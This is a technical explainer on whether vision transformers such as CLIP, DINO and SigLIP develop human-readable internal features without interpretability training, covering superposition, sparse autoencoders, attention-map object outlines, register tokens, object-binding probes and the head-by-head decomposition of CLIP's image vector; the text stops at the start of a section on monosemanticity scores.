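# Do vision transformers learn interpretable, decomposed representations without being trained for interpretability?

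## Vision transformers and what it means for a representation to decompose

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed that ViTs could match the best convolutional networks, the older standard for images, with enough training data. ViTs now supply the image features for many larger systems, including language models that accept pictures. Engineers train ViTs to classify images, to match images to captions, or to give similar outputs for different views of one picture. None of these objectives requires internal parts that a person could understand, yet many researchers report finding them.

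Researchers hold three views on whether vision transformers learn decomposed representations. The first is that the network's own components (its neurons and attention heads) are already readable. The second is that readable features exist but are mixed across many neurons, so recovering them requires an extra tool. The third is that ordinary training does not generally produce a human-readable decomposition, even if some readable pieces appear. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "decomposed".

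### One image through the network

ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, cuts a 224 × 224 colour photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of width 768. (The two 768s match by coincidence; ViT-Large maps the same patch to 1,024 numbers.) The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, because the architecture itself carries almost no information about which patches are next to each other. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The network also places one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token starts out identical for every image and gathers information from the patches.

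The tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two blocks. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens entering layer $\ell$ and LN for a normalisation step, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the layer as

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

MSA, the attention block, has 12 attention heads and is the only place where tokens exchange information. For each token, a head computes a relevance score against every token in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from the tokens in those proportions. The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to 768. ViT-Base has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in all.

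The "+" in each equation matters a great deal for what follows. A block never overwrites a token's vector; it adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and the class token's final total serves as the summary of the image. It is therefore possible to write that summary as a sum, as Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) did in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*:

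$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{\ell} c_{\ell,\text{MLP}} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} c_{\ell,h,t}$$

Here $c_{\ell,h,t}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ carries over from token $t$. For ViT-B/16 the sum has 28,381 terms: 12 × 12 × 197 from the heads, 12 from the MLP blocks, and the starting vector. The formula holds for plain ViTs. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that variants that restrict attention to windows or grids need a different treatment.

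### The ordinary training objectives

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the original vision transformers to predict image labels. A small classifier takes the final class token as input, and training adjusts the whole network so that the classifier outputs the right label. Their datasets ranged from ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images, to JFT, an in-house Google collection with 18,000 classes and 303 million images.

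CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learns from captions instead of labels. It consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image–caption pairs. In each batch of $N$ pairs, the networks learn to identify the $N$ true pairings among the $N \times N$ possible ones. With a batch of 32,768, there are more than a billion possible pairings at each step. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of true pairs and lowers it for the rest.

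*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which turns the same task into independent yes-or-no questions about whether an image and a text match. For image vector $x_i$ and text vector $y_j$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s_{ij}(t\,x_i \cdot y_j + b)})$, where $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds captioning and some of the self-supervised losses described below. It also has no class token and instead pools the patch tokens with a final attention layer.

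The DINO models are trained without labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original method, which takes several random crops of each image, two large and the rest small. A "student" network receives every crop and a "teacher" network receives only the large ones. Training moves the student's output on one crop towards the teacher's output on another. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's past weights, which is why the method is called "self-distillation". Two adjustments to the teacher's outputs keep both networks from giving the same output for every image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level version, in which the student is trained to match the teacher's vectors for patches masked in the student's input.

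### What counts as "not trained for interpretability"

The condition that a model not be trained for interpretability excludes ViTs with human-readable parts built in, since finding such parts in them would be unsurprising. *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes several. ConceptTransformer explains its outputs through attention over concepts that people have defined and annotated. ViT-NeT routes its decisions through a tree of visual prototypes. The paper's own model, IA-ViT, adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One trains a simple "interpreter" module to imitate the main classifier's predictions, and the other aligns the interpreter's attention with the main network's.

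Two kinds of training are borderline cases. The first is training on captions, which bring human concepts into the training signal because people wrote them. Radford and colleagues built CLIP's dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. A direction for "dog" in CLIP is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous structure than the same direction would be in DINO, which was trained without captions. The second is the training of SigLIP 2, which goes further by adding a temporary decoder that has to predict the box around the region a caption describes.

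The other borderline case is DINOv3. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that long training kept improving the class token while it spoiled the patch tokens. Segmentation accuracy started to fall after about 200,000 training steps, and patch vectors grew steadily more similar to the class token, which means they held less about their own location. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, takes the matrix of dot products between all pairs of patch vectors in an image and pulls it towards the same matrix from an earlier checkpoint:

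$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

$X_S$ holds the current patch vectors, one per row, and $X_G$ the earlier ones. This objective promotes clean local features, but it does not require them to be interpretable. Applying the same rotation to every patch vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the loss does not favor aligning a concept with any particular coordinate. "Local" also covers more than one property. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared standard Gram anchoring with a version that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In a Base-size model, the DINO version was much better at matching the same spot across two views, with mixed effects on how well a decoder could recover the patch's appearance. In a Large model, it improved the recovery of appearance in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching.

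CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 all count as ordinary training below, with these reservations.

### Four claims that people run together

The claim that a ViT trained to name bird species "represents water in the background" could mean at least four things.

Saying that a representation decomposes could mean that a probe can read the information out of it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's activations. If it can tell from the final class token whether an image contains water, then the token holds that information in a form a simple classifier can use. Siméoni and colleagues tracked DINOv3 this way, with one linear classifier on the class token for ImageNet labels and another on the patch tokens for segmentation. But the researcher chose the label, and the probe can combine hundreds of coordinates in whatever proportions work. A good score therefore doesn't show whether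 the network has any unit for water, or whether water affects the species it predicts.

It could mean that the vector is a sum of parts, one of which is the water part. The residual-stream formula above already gives such a sum for every plain ViT, even an untrained one with random weights. Any vector can also be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so we learn little from any one split without a reason to prefer it to the others.

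A stronger reading is that the part has one meaning, so it responds to water and nothing else. Such a part is monosemantic. A part that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic, like the neuron in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A label that fits a part's strongest examples is not enough to show that the part has one meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic grader gave the explanation "fires on the word stop" a high score because it covered every case where the unit fired, even though it also covered a great many where the unit did not fire.

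Finally, the claim could be that the model uses the part, so that removing it changes the output. Testing this requires an intervention, typically an ablation, in which the researcher deletes or replaces the part and runs the network again. The bird classifier might have a clean water direction that no later layer uses. A model can also use a good deal of information that the recovered parts miss. Gao and colleagues recovered 16 million units from GPT-4's activations, many with quickly recognisable patterns. But when they ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from those units, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

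### Features as directions

Most work on the second and third of those readings relies on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a left-facing curve. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum

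$$x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + f_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current image. Working out whether there is fur in a picture may take a very nonlinear computation. The hypothesis covers only the last step, from the feature strengths to the vector.

These directions need not coincide with neurons. When a layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, there is some reason to expect features to align with individual units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The hidden layers of a ViT's MLP blocks have a privileged basis, but the residual stream mostly lacks one. Leaving the normalisation steps aside, rotating all the residual stream's vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would change the coordinates completely without changing the network's behaviour. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an individual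 MLP neuron is interpretable, while in the residual stream one has to search for interpretable directions.

For vision models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn the hypothesis into three conditions that a researcher can check: there are many more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few are active for any one input. They add that these conditions do not guarantee that a direction means anything to a person, although the hypothesis in its usual form includes human meaning.

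### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A representation can use more directions than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A small example shows how this works and what its drawbacks are.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions to store three features. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart, with fur at (1, 0), wheels at (−0.5, 0.87) and lettering at (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores an image by adding up the directions of the features in it. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

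| In the image | Stored vector | Dot products (fur, wheels, lettering) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is perfect because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, the readout recovers the right two features, but each has a value of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the readout recovers none of them.

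Superposition gives a lower error than dropping a feature when features rarely appear together. Suppose fur, wheels and lettering each appear independently in 5 per cent of images. About 95 per cent of the images that contain any of the three then contain exactly one, and the squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.004 per image. Giving fur and wheels an axis each and dropping lettering would raise the average error to 0.05, about twelve times as much. If each feature instead appears in half of all images, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.5 with one feature dropped.

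Each coordinate can be read like a neuron. The first is 1 for fur and −0.5 for both wheels and lettering, so it responds to all three. The second is 0.87 for wheels and −0.87 for lettering. Rotating the axes cannot help, because two axes cannot give three features one each. Misalignment differs from superposition because rotation can fix it. If two features were at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the axes, both coordinates would respond to both features, but a rotation would give each feature its own axis. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for why a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features.

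Training also produces the triangle. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features through a narrow layer and recover them with this kind of ReLU readout. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. For five features, each active 5 per cent of the time, it was a regular pentagon. When the features were common, a similar network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. A version without the ReLU never used superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and a ViT trained on photographs is very different from a toy network with five features.

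### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store its features in superposition, reading its neurons will not reveal them, and a probe finds only what someone already thought to look for. The usual tool for recovering them without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, an encoder turns the vector $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

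$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The code usually has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

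that is, the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. Researchers normally hold each decoder column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making the code tiny and the columns long.

The three-feature example shows what the penalty does. If an SAE has three latents whose decoder columns are the fur, wheels and lettering directions, and its offsets are zero, the code (1, 0, 0) exactly rebuilds (1, 0), the stored vector for fur alone. So does (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the extra 0.5 in each of the three directions cancels out. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty makes the total loss 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Training therefore favours the first code, which describes a furry animal using only the fur latent.

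The penalty has a side effect. If the fur latent takes the value $s$, the loss is $(1-s)^2 + 0.1s$, which is lowest at $s = 0.95$. The SAE gains by slightly under-reporting every feature, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. The top-k variant avoids it. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the $k$ largest activations, and Gao and colleagues brought the idea to large language models:

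$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder sets everything outside the top $k$ to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. But someone has to choose $k$, and the same $k$ applies to a blank wall and a crowded street. Suppose an image has fur at strength 1 and wheels at strength 0.6, and the encoder takes dot products with the three directions. It gets 0.7 for fur, 0.1 for wheels and −0.8 for lettering. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the fur and drops the wheels. The numbers are larger in practice. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) gave their SAEs 8,192 latents and allowed 32, 64 or 128 to be active per image.

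A low reconstruction loss does not prove that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each possible vector, without finding any structure.

The SAE is trained after the ViT and doesn't change the ViT's weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Pach and colleagues (2025) ran ImageNet pictures through a trained CLIP model, saved the class-token vectors from several layers, and trained SAEs on them. The resulting latents scored as far more monosemantic than CLIP's original neurons. A researcher can test a latent by feeding an edited reconstruction back into the network while it runs, which changes the output for that image but not the model's weights.

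## The view that the network's own parts are already readable

Suppose photographs vary in ten colours, ten shapes and ten settings. A network needs 1,000 detectors to have one for every combination, but only 30 to have one for each colour, shape and setting. Those 30 can also handle combinations that never appeared in training. A ViT has a limited number of heads and neurons for processing millions of varied images, so sharing detectors should lower its loss. On this view, training itself divides the work among separate parts, so a researcher can find a colour detector, see what it feeds into, and switch it off without first having to decompose the network.

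The strongest version of this view is Cammarata's claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks", single neurons included. There is some evidence against this for ViT neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated neurons and sparse autoencoder latents without knowing which was which. Both groups found the latents clearly more interpretable at every layer. The best evidence for the view in ViTs comes from attention.

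The argument from reuse explains why a network would represent colour separately from shape, but not why it would use individual neurons to do so, since 30 directions that cut across all the neurons would work as well as 30 neurons. Attention heads are more promising candidates for readable parts, because the architecture fixes their boundaries. Each head has its own weights and attention pattern, so mixing two heads' outputs generally changes what the network computes, whereas rotating the residual stream does not.

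### Object outlines in attention maps

The best-known evidence is a set of pictures from the original DINO model. Caron and colleagues plotted how strongly the class token attended to each image patch in each head of the last layer. The bright patches often traced the outline of the main object, and different heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. DINO's training used no labels or object outlines.

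To measure this, they made a mask from the most-attended patches that together held 60 per cent of a head's attention. They compared it with the outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset of annotated photographs, using Jaccard similarity, which is the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. For a small ViT with 16-pixel patches, the best head scored 45.9 after DINO training, 27.3 after training on labels, and 22.0 with random weights. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7, 23.7 and 21.8, so training on labels improved only slightly on random weights at both patch sizes.

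This probably happens because DINO trains on different crops of the same image. The student network may receive a crop showing only a dog's ear, and its output has to match the teacher's output for a much larger crop, perhaps the whole dog in a garden. An output that depends on the dog will agree across crops more often than one that depends on whichever bit of lawn is in view. Locating the object therefore helps with the training task, even though the task isn't defined in terms of objects.

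DINO's training method is not essential, however. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer of several ViTs and found that three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) gave masks comparable to DINO's. Models trained on labels or captions did much worse in their late layers but came closer to the self-supervised models in their early and middle layers. The training objective may therefore affect whether an outline lasts to the final layer more than whether it forms. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports clean outlines after ordinary label training in a redesigned transformer called CRATE. This is weaker evidence about standard ViTs, because CRATE's designers built its layers to have a mathematically transparent purpose.

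An attention map also shows only where a head draws information from, not what that information is. The scores above are for the best head, which the researchers picked by comparing every head with the right answer. Even that head's mask overlaps the true outline by less than half.

### Background patches that hold global information

Larger models had a more serious problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that DINOv2 had worse attention maps than its predecessor, DINO, although it was bigger and generally better. A few bright spots appeared in empty background such as sky, and the tokens at those spots had vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens made up 2.4 per cent of patch tokens, emerged around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of the training run.

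Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what information these outlier tokens held. A linear classifier predicted a normal token's position in the image correctly 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 per cent. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but they were better for identifying the subject of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft models, a classifier given a single normal patch token was right 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for a single outlier and 87.3 per cent for the class token. The network had apparently overwritten the tokens for patches that looked just like their neighbours and used them to store information about the whole image.

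This undermines the simplest reading of a ViT, that the token for a patch of sky represents sky. It also distorts the attention maps. Attention weights sum to one, so when a few background tokens take a large share, less is left for the object and a 60 per cent threshold selects the wrong patches.

Darcet and colleagues remedied this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input sequence to hold the information, and discarding them at the output. Like the class token, registers start out the same for every image. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and four added less than 2 per cent to the computation. The long vectors now appeared in the registers instead of the patches. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a ViT's features without supervision, correctly located an object in 55.4 per cent of PASCAL VOC 2007 images using DINOv2 with registers,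 up from 35.3 per cent without them. That is still below the 61.9 per cent reported for the original DINO. Registers also raised the result for DeiT-III, a ViT trained on labels, from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent, but slightly lowered it for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

Some registers attended to different objects in the same scene, although they were not explicitly trained to. This is the kind of division of labour the view predicts, but Darcet and colleagues show it only for selected registers and images.

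Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes they examined. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of the original results but also found outliers in small models, including the Small version of DeiT-III. The Base version of OpenCLIP had roughly as many outliers as the much larger Huge version, or more. They also found that a patch in the Large DINOv2 model can dominate the attention map without having an unusually long vector, although the earlier paper had treated the two properties as one. A clean map of vector lengths therefore does not guarantee a clean attention map. Why outliers form is still an open question.

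*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons. Editing those neurons' activations while the model runs imitates the effect of registers without retraining. This supports the claim that networks consist of separable parts, because a specific set of neurons does a specific job. But that job is internal bookkeeping, which shows that a part can have a clear function without representing anything a person would name in the image.

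### Whether two patches belong to the same object

An attention map that separates foreground from background still doesn't show whether the network distinguishes one dog from the dog beside it. Cognitive scientists call the grouping of features into individual objects "binding", and some have argued that ViTs lack the machinery for it. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that receives two patch tokens, $x$ and $y$, from the same image and estimates the probability that they lie on the same object:

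$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the probe learns $W$ and $b$ from images in which annotators have outlined every object. Multiplying $x$ by $y$ is important. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for every patch of the left-hand dog and −1 for every patch of the right-hand dog. The product of two patches' values is then +1 if they belong to the same dog and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 2 or −2 for patches of the same dog and 0 for patches of different dogs, so a probe that only adds has no single cut-off that separates the two cases. Li and colleagues found that probes that multiply performed far better than probes that add. They point out that attention also multiplies pairs of token vectors, so a later layer could use the same signal.

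Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. Using a single threshold on the distance between the two patch embeddings gives 77.2 per cent accuracy. The table lists the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Self-distillation, no labels | 90.2% |
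| ViT-Large | ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-Large | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four models have much the same architecture, so the differences between their results suggest that the signal comes from the training objective. MAE does not beat even the distance rule. Yet in *Teaching Matters* its attention maps outlined objects about as well as DINO's, so a model can pick out the foreground without encoding which patches belong together.

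A harder test used a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly distinguished the cars from one another. In later layers, it began to treat all the red cars as one. Information about each patch's position also faded late in the network, which is consistent with this result because only position distinguishes the two identical cars.

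Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the signal. They took the component of each token that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the image's patches. Accuracy, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 35.1 to 28.2 on instance segmentation, which requires separating individual objects. It fell from 44.1 to 39.2 on semantic segmentation, which requires only the right class for each patch. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch of an object that object's average component, the instance score rose from 35.1 to 37.0, but the semantic score fell slightly, from 44.1 to 43.6.

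These results are consistent with the network relying on the signal, but scrambling any large component of a layer might do similar damage. The reported comparison has no control that shuffles an unrelated component of the same size. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on downstream tasks. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with the next layer's attention weights, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two middle-layer cases they show.

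What the probe detects may also be less than a sense of individual objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked only at pairs that do belong to the same object and measured how the probe's estimate changes with the distance $d$ between them. It followed the curve

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

a decline that levels off at a floor $c$. On the largest objects in DINOv3, the estimate fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for those more than 22 apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches and 61.6 per cent for objects of 64 or more. CLIP showed the same kind of decline, with a somewhat longer range.

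As Singal says, some decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The floor is more informative and seems to reflect class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap for a simple measure of feature similarity. So the signal seems to combine whether patches are close together and coherent with whether they show the same kind of thing, which is useful for finding objects but does not amount to a separate record for each one.

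Binding is weak evidence that a network's parts are readable as they stand. A probe restricted to one weight per coordinate did worse than one that could combine coordinates, so the signal is spread across many of them. Li and colleagues also needed annotated outlines to find it. They have good evidence that ViTs learn something about objects without being trained to, but no one can identify the neuron or head that encodes it.

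### Splitting CLIP's image vector by head and patch

The most detailed case for individual heads being readable comes from CLIP. Because of the residual stream, the final class token is a sum of contributions, including a term $c_{\ell,h,t}$ for what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ carries over from token $t$. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, compares each contribution with sentences, which is possible because CLIP's image and text vectors share a space.

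The derivation takes two steps. Leaving out the normalisation, each head's term is the token's vector times a fixed matrix $W_{\ell,h}$ and the attention weight $\alpha$ that the class token gives it:

$$c_{\ell,h,t} = \alpha_{\ell,h,t}\, W_{\ell,h}\, z_t^{\ell-1}.$$

CLIP then multiplies the finished class token by a matrix $P$, which maps it into the shared space. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the image vector is the class token's sum with each term multiplied by $P$.

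This still holds with the normalisation before $P$, because the normalisation shifts and rescales the class token by amounts that one can record while the network processes the image and then include in the terms.

Summing the terms over tokens gives one vector per head, $\sum_t P c_{\ell,h,t}$, and summing them over layers and heads gives one vector per patch, $\sum_{\ell,h} P c_{\ell,h,t}$. Because dot products also distribute over sums, an image's dot product with the text vector for "a photo of a dog" equals the sum of each contribution's dot product with that vector. We can therefore identify which heads or patches raised the score for "dog".

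Most of the terms have little direct effect. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLP blocks in a Large CLIP model with their averages over many images, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. That leaves 64 heads, 16 in each of the last four layers, to account for most of the image vector.

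This counts only direct contributions. An early MLP block may add almost nothing to the final sum and still be essential, because it changes the tokens that the late heads take as input. Grouping by patch can also mislead, because by layer 23 the token for a patch of sky may hold information from anywhere in the image, as the outlier tokens do, and the formula would still attribute that information to the sky patch. In practice the grouping works fairly well. When the researchers turned the patch scores for an image's class name into a mask, the mask labelled 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison.

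### Labelling a head with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to find out what a head does. It searches for a short list of sentences whose directions account for most of the variation in the head's output across images.

For example, a head with a two-dimensional output might produce (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) on four images. The candidate descriptions are "red", "warm-toned" and "round". TextSpan takes the dot product of each description's vector with all four outputs and computes the variance of the results. "Red" gives 3, 3, −3 and −3, and its variance of 9 is the highest, so TextSpan lists it first.

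The algorithm then removes the "red" direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the algorithm recomputes the variances.

| Description | Direction | Variance, round 1 | Direction left over | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Warm-toned | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| Round | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

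"Round" comes second. Without the removal step, "warm-toned" would have come second, even though it mostly repeats "red". "Red" explains 9 of the outputs' total variance of 10, so a person reading the list would reasonably call this a colour head with a slight sensitivity to shape.

The real version used 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT and chose up to 60 for each head. For many heads, the top sentences share an obvious theme. One head's list begins with sentences about charcoal gray, sepia and a minimalist white backdrop. Another has a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and a third has the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads' lists deal with textures, letters of the alphabet or the number of things in the picture.

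Several checks support the labels. The images for which a head's output is closest to its top sentence tend to fit that sentence. Searching for similar images with the colour head alone returns pictures with similar colours, and the counting head, given a picture of two objects, returns other pictures of two objects. When a location head's output pointed towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches responsible were those showing the Eiffel Tower. Removing the location heads made a bird classifier less dependent on backgrounds, so the model uses those heads.

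Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's output with its projection onto its 60 sentences, averaged out everything else, and still got 72.8 per cent on ImageNet. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a Large ViT divides 1,024 dimensions among 16 heads. Each head's output therefore varies in only about 64 independent directions, and 60 sentences will span nearly all of them whatever the sentences mean. More telling evidence is that the descriptive sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did at every list length from 10 to 60.

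Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role, but they don't say how many lack one. We can estimate this roughly from their published lists of the top five sentences for each head. In layer 22, about ten of the 16 lists have an evident theme, such as animals or the seasons. In layer 20, most do not. A typical list there has sentences about a police car, Laos, a remote alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. We can't tell from the lists whether such a head has no coherent role, has a role that is missing from the candidate sentences, or makes sense only in combination with other heads.

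Heads seem to be easier to interpret in larger models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and computed an entanglement score, which is higher when different heads share the same properties. The two Large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four Base models scored between 0.44 and 0.54. The researchers labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest from those examples. A language model asked for the common property of five phrases will usually give one, so these labels probably make the heads look somewhat more interpretable than they are.

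### Heads in models without a text encoder

CLIP may be unusually easy to interpret. It is trained to match image vectors to the vectors of their captions, so its heads write into a space shaped by language. DINO and label-trained ViTs have no such space, so TextSpan cannot be run on them directly.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian and colleagues address this by translating other models' representations into CLIP's. They first split a model's final vector into contributions from its components, using a procedure that works out the split automatically for different architectures. They then learn linear maps from those contributions to CLIP's space, using CLIP's vectors for the same images as the target. This lets them compare a DINO head with sentences as they would a CLIP head. They applied the method to DeiT, DINO and DINOv2,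 and to Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image.

They rank all the components by their importance for a given property, such as colour or texture, instead of assigning each component one role. The rankings were good enough to retrieve images by a chosen property and to reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading cues. This is evidence that heads specialise to some degree even when trained without captions. But a ranking is a weaker result than a label for each component, since several heads can contribute to "texture" and each can also contribute to other properties. The vocabulary also comes from CLIP, so if a DINO head responds to something that captions rarely mention, the translation will either miss it or describe it as the nearest thing that captions do mention.

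## The view that readable features exist but are mixed across neurons

The second view is that ordinary training produces features with one meaning each, but the network stores them in superposition, so a researcher needs a tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that "vision transformers learn decomposable, interpretable representations even without explicit supervision."

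If this view is right, an SAE's latents should look more coherent than the network's neurons. Some latents should match categories that neither the network nor the SAE was given as labels, and editing a latent should change the output in the way its apparent meaning suggests.

### The monosemanticity score

If a unit responds to only one thing, the images that excite it should resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* turns this idea into a score for each unit $k$:

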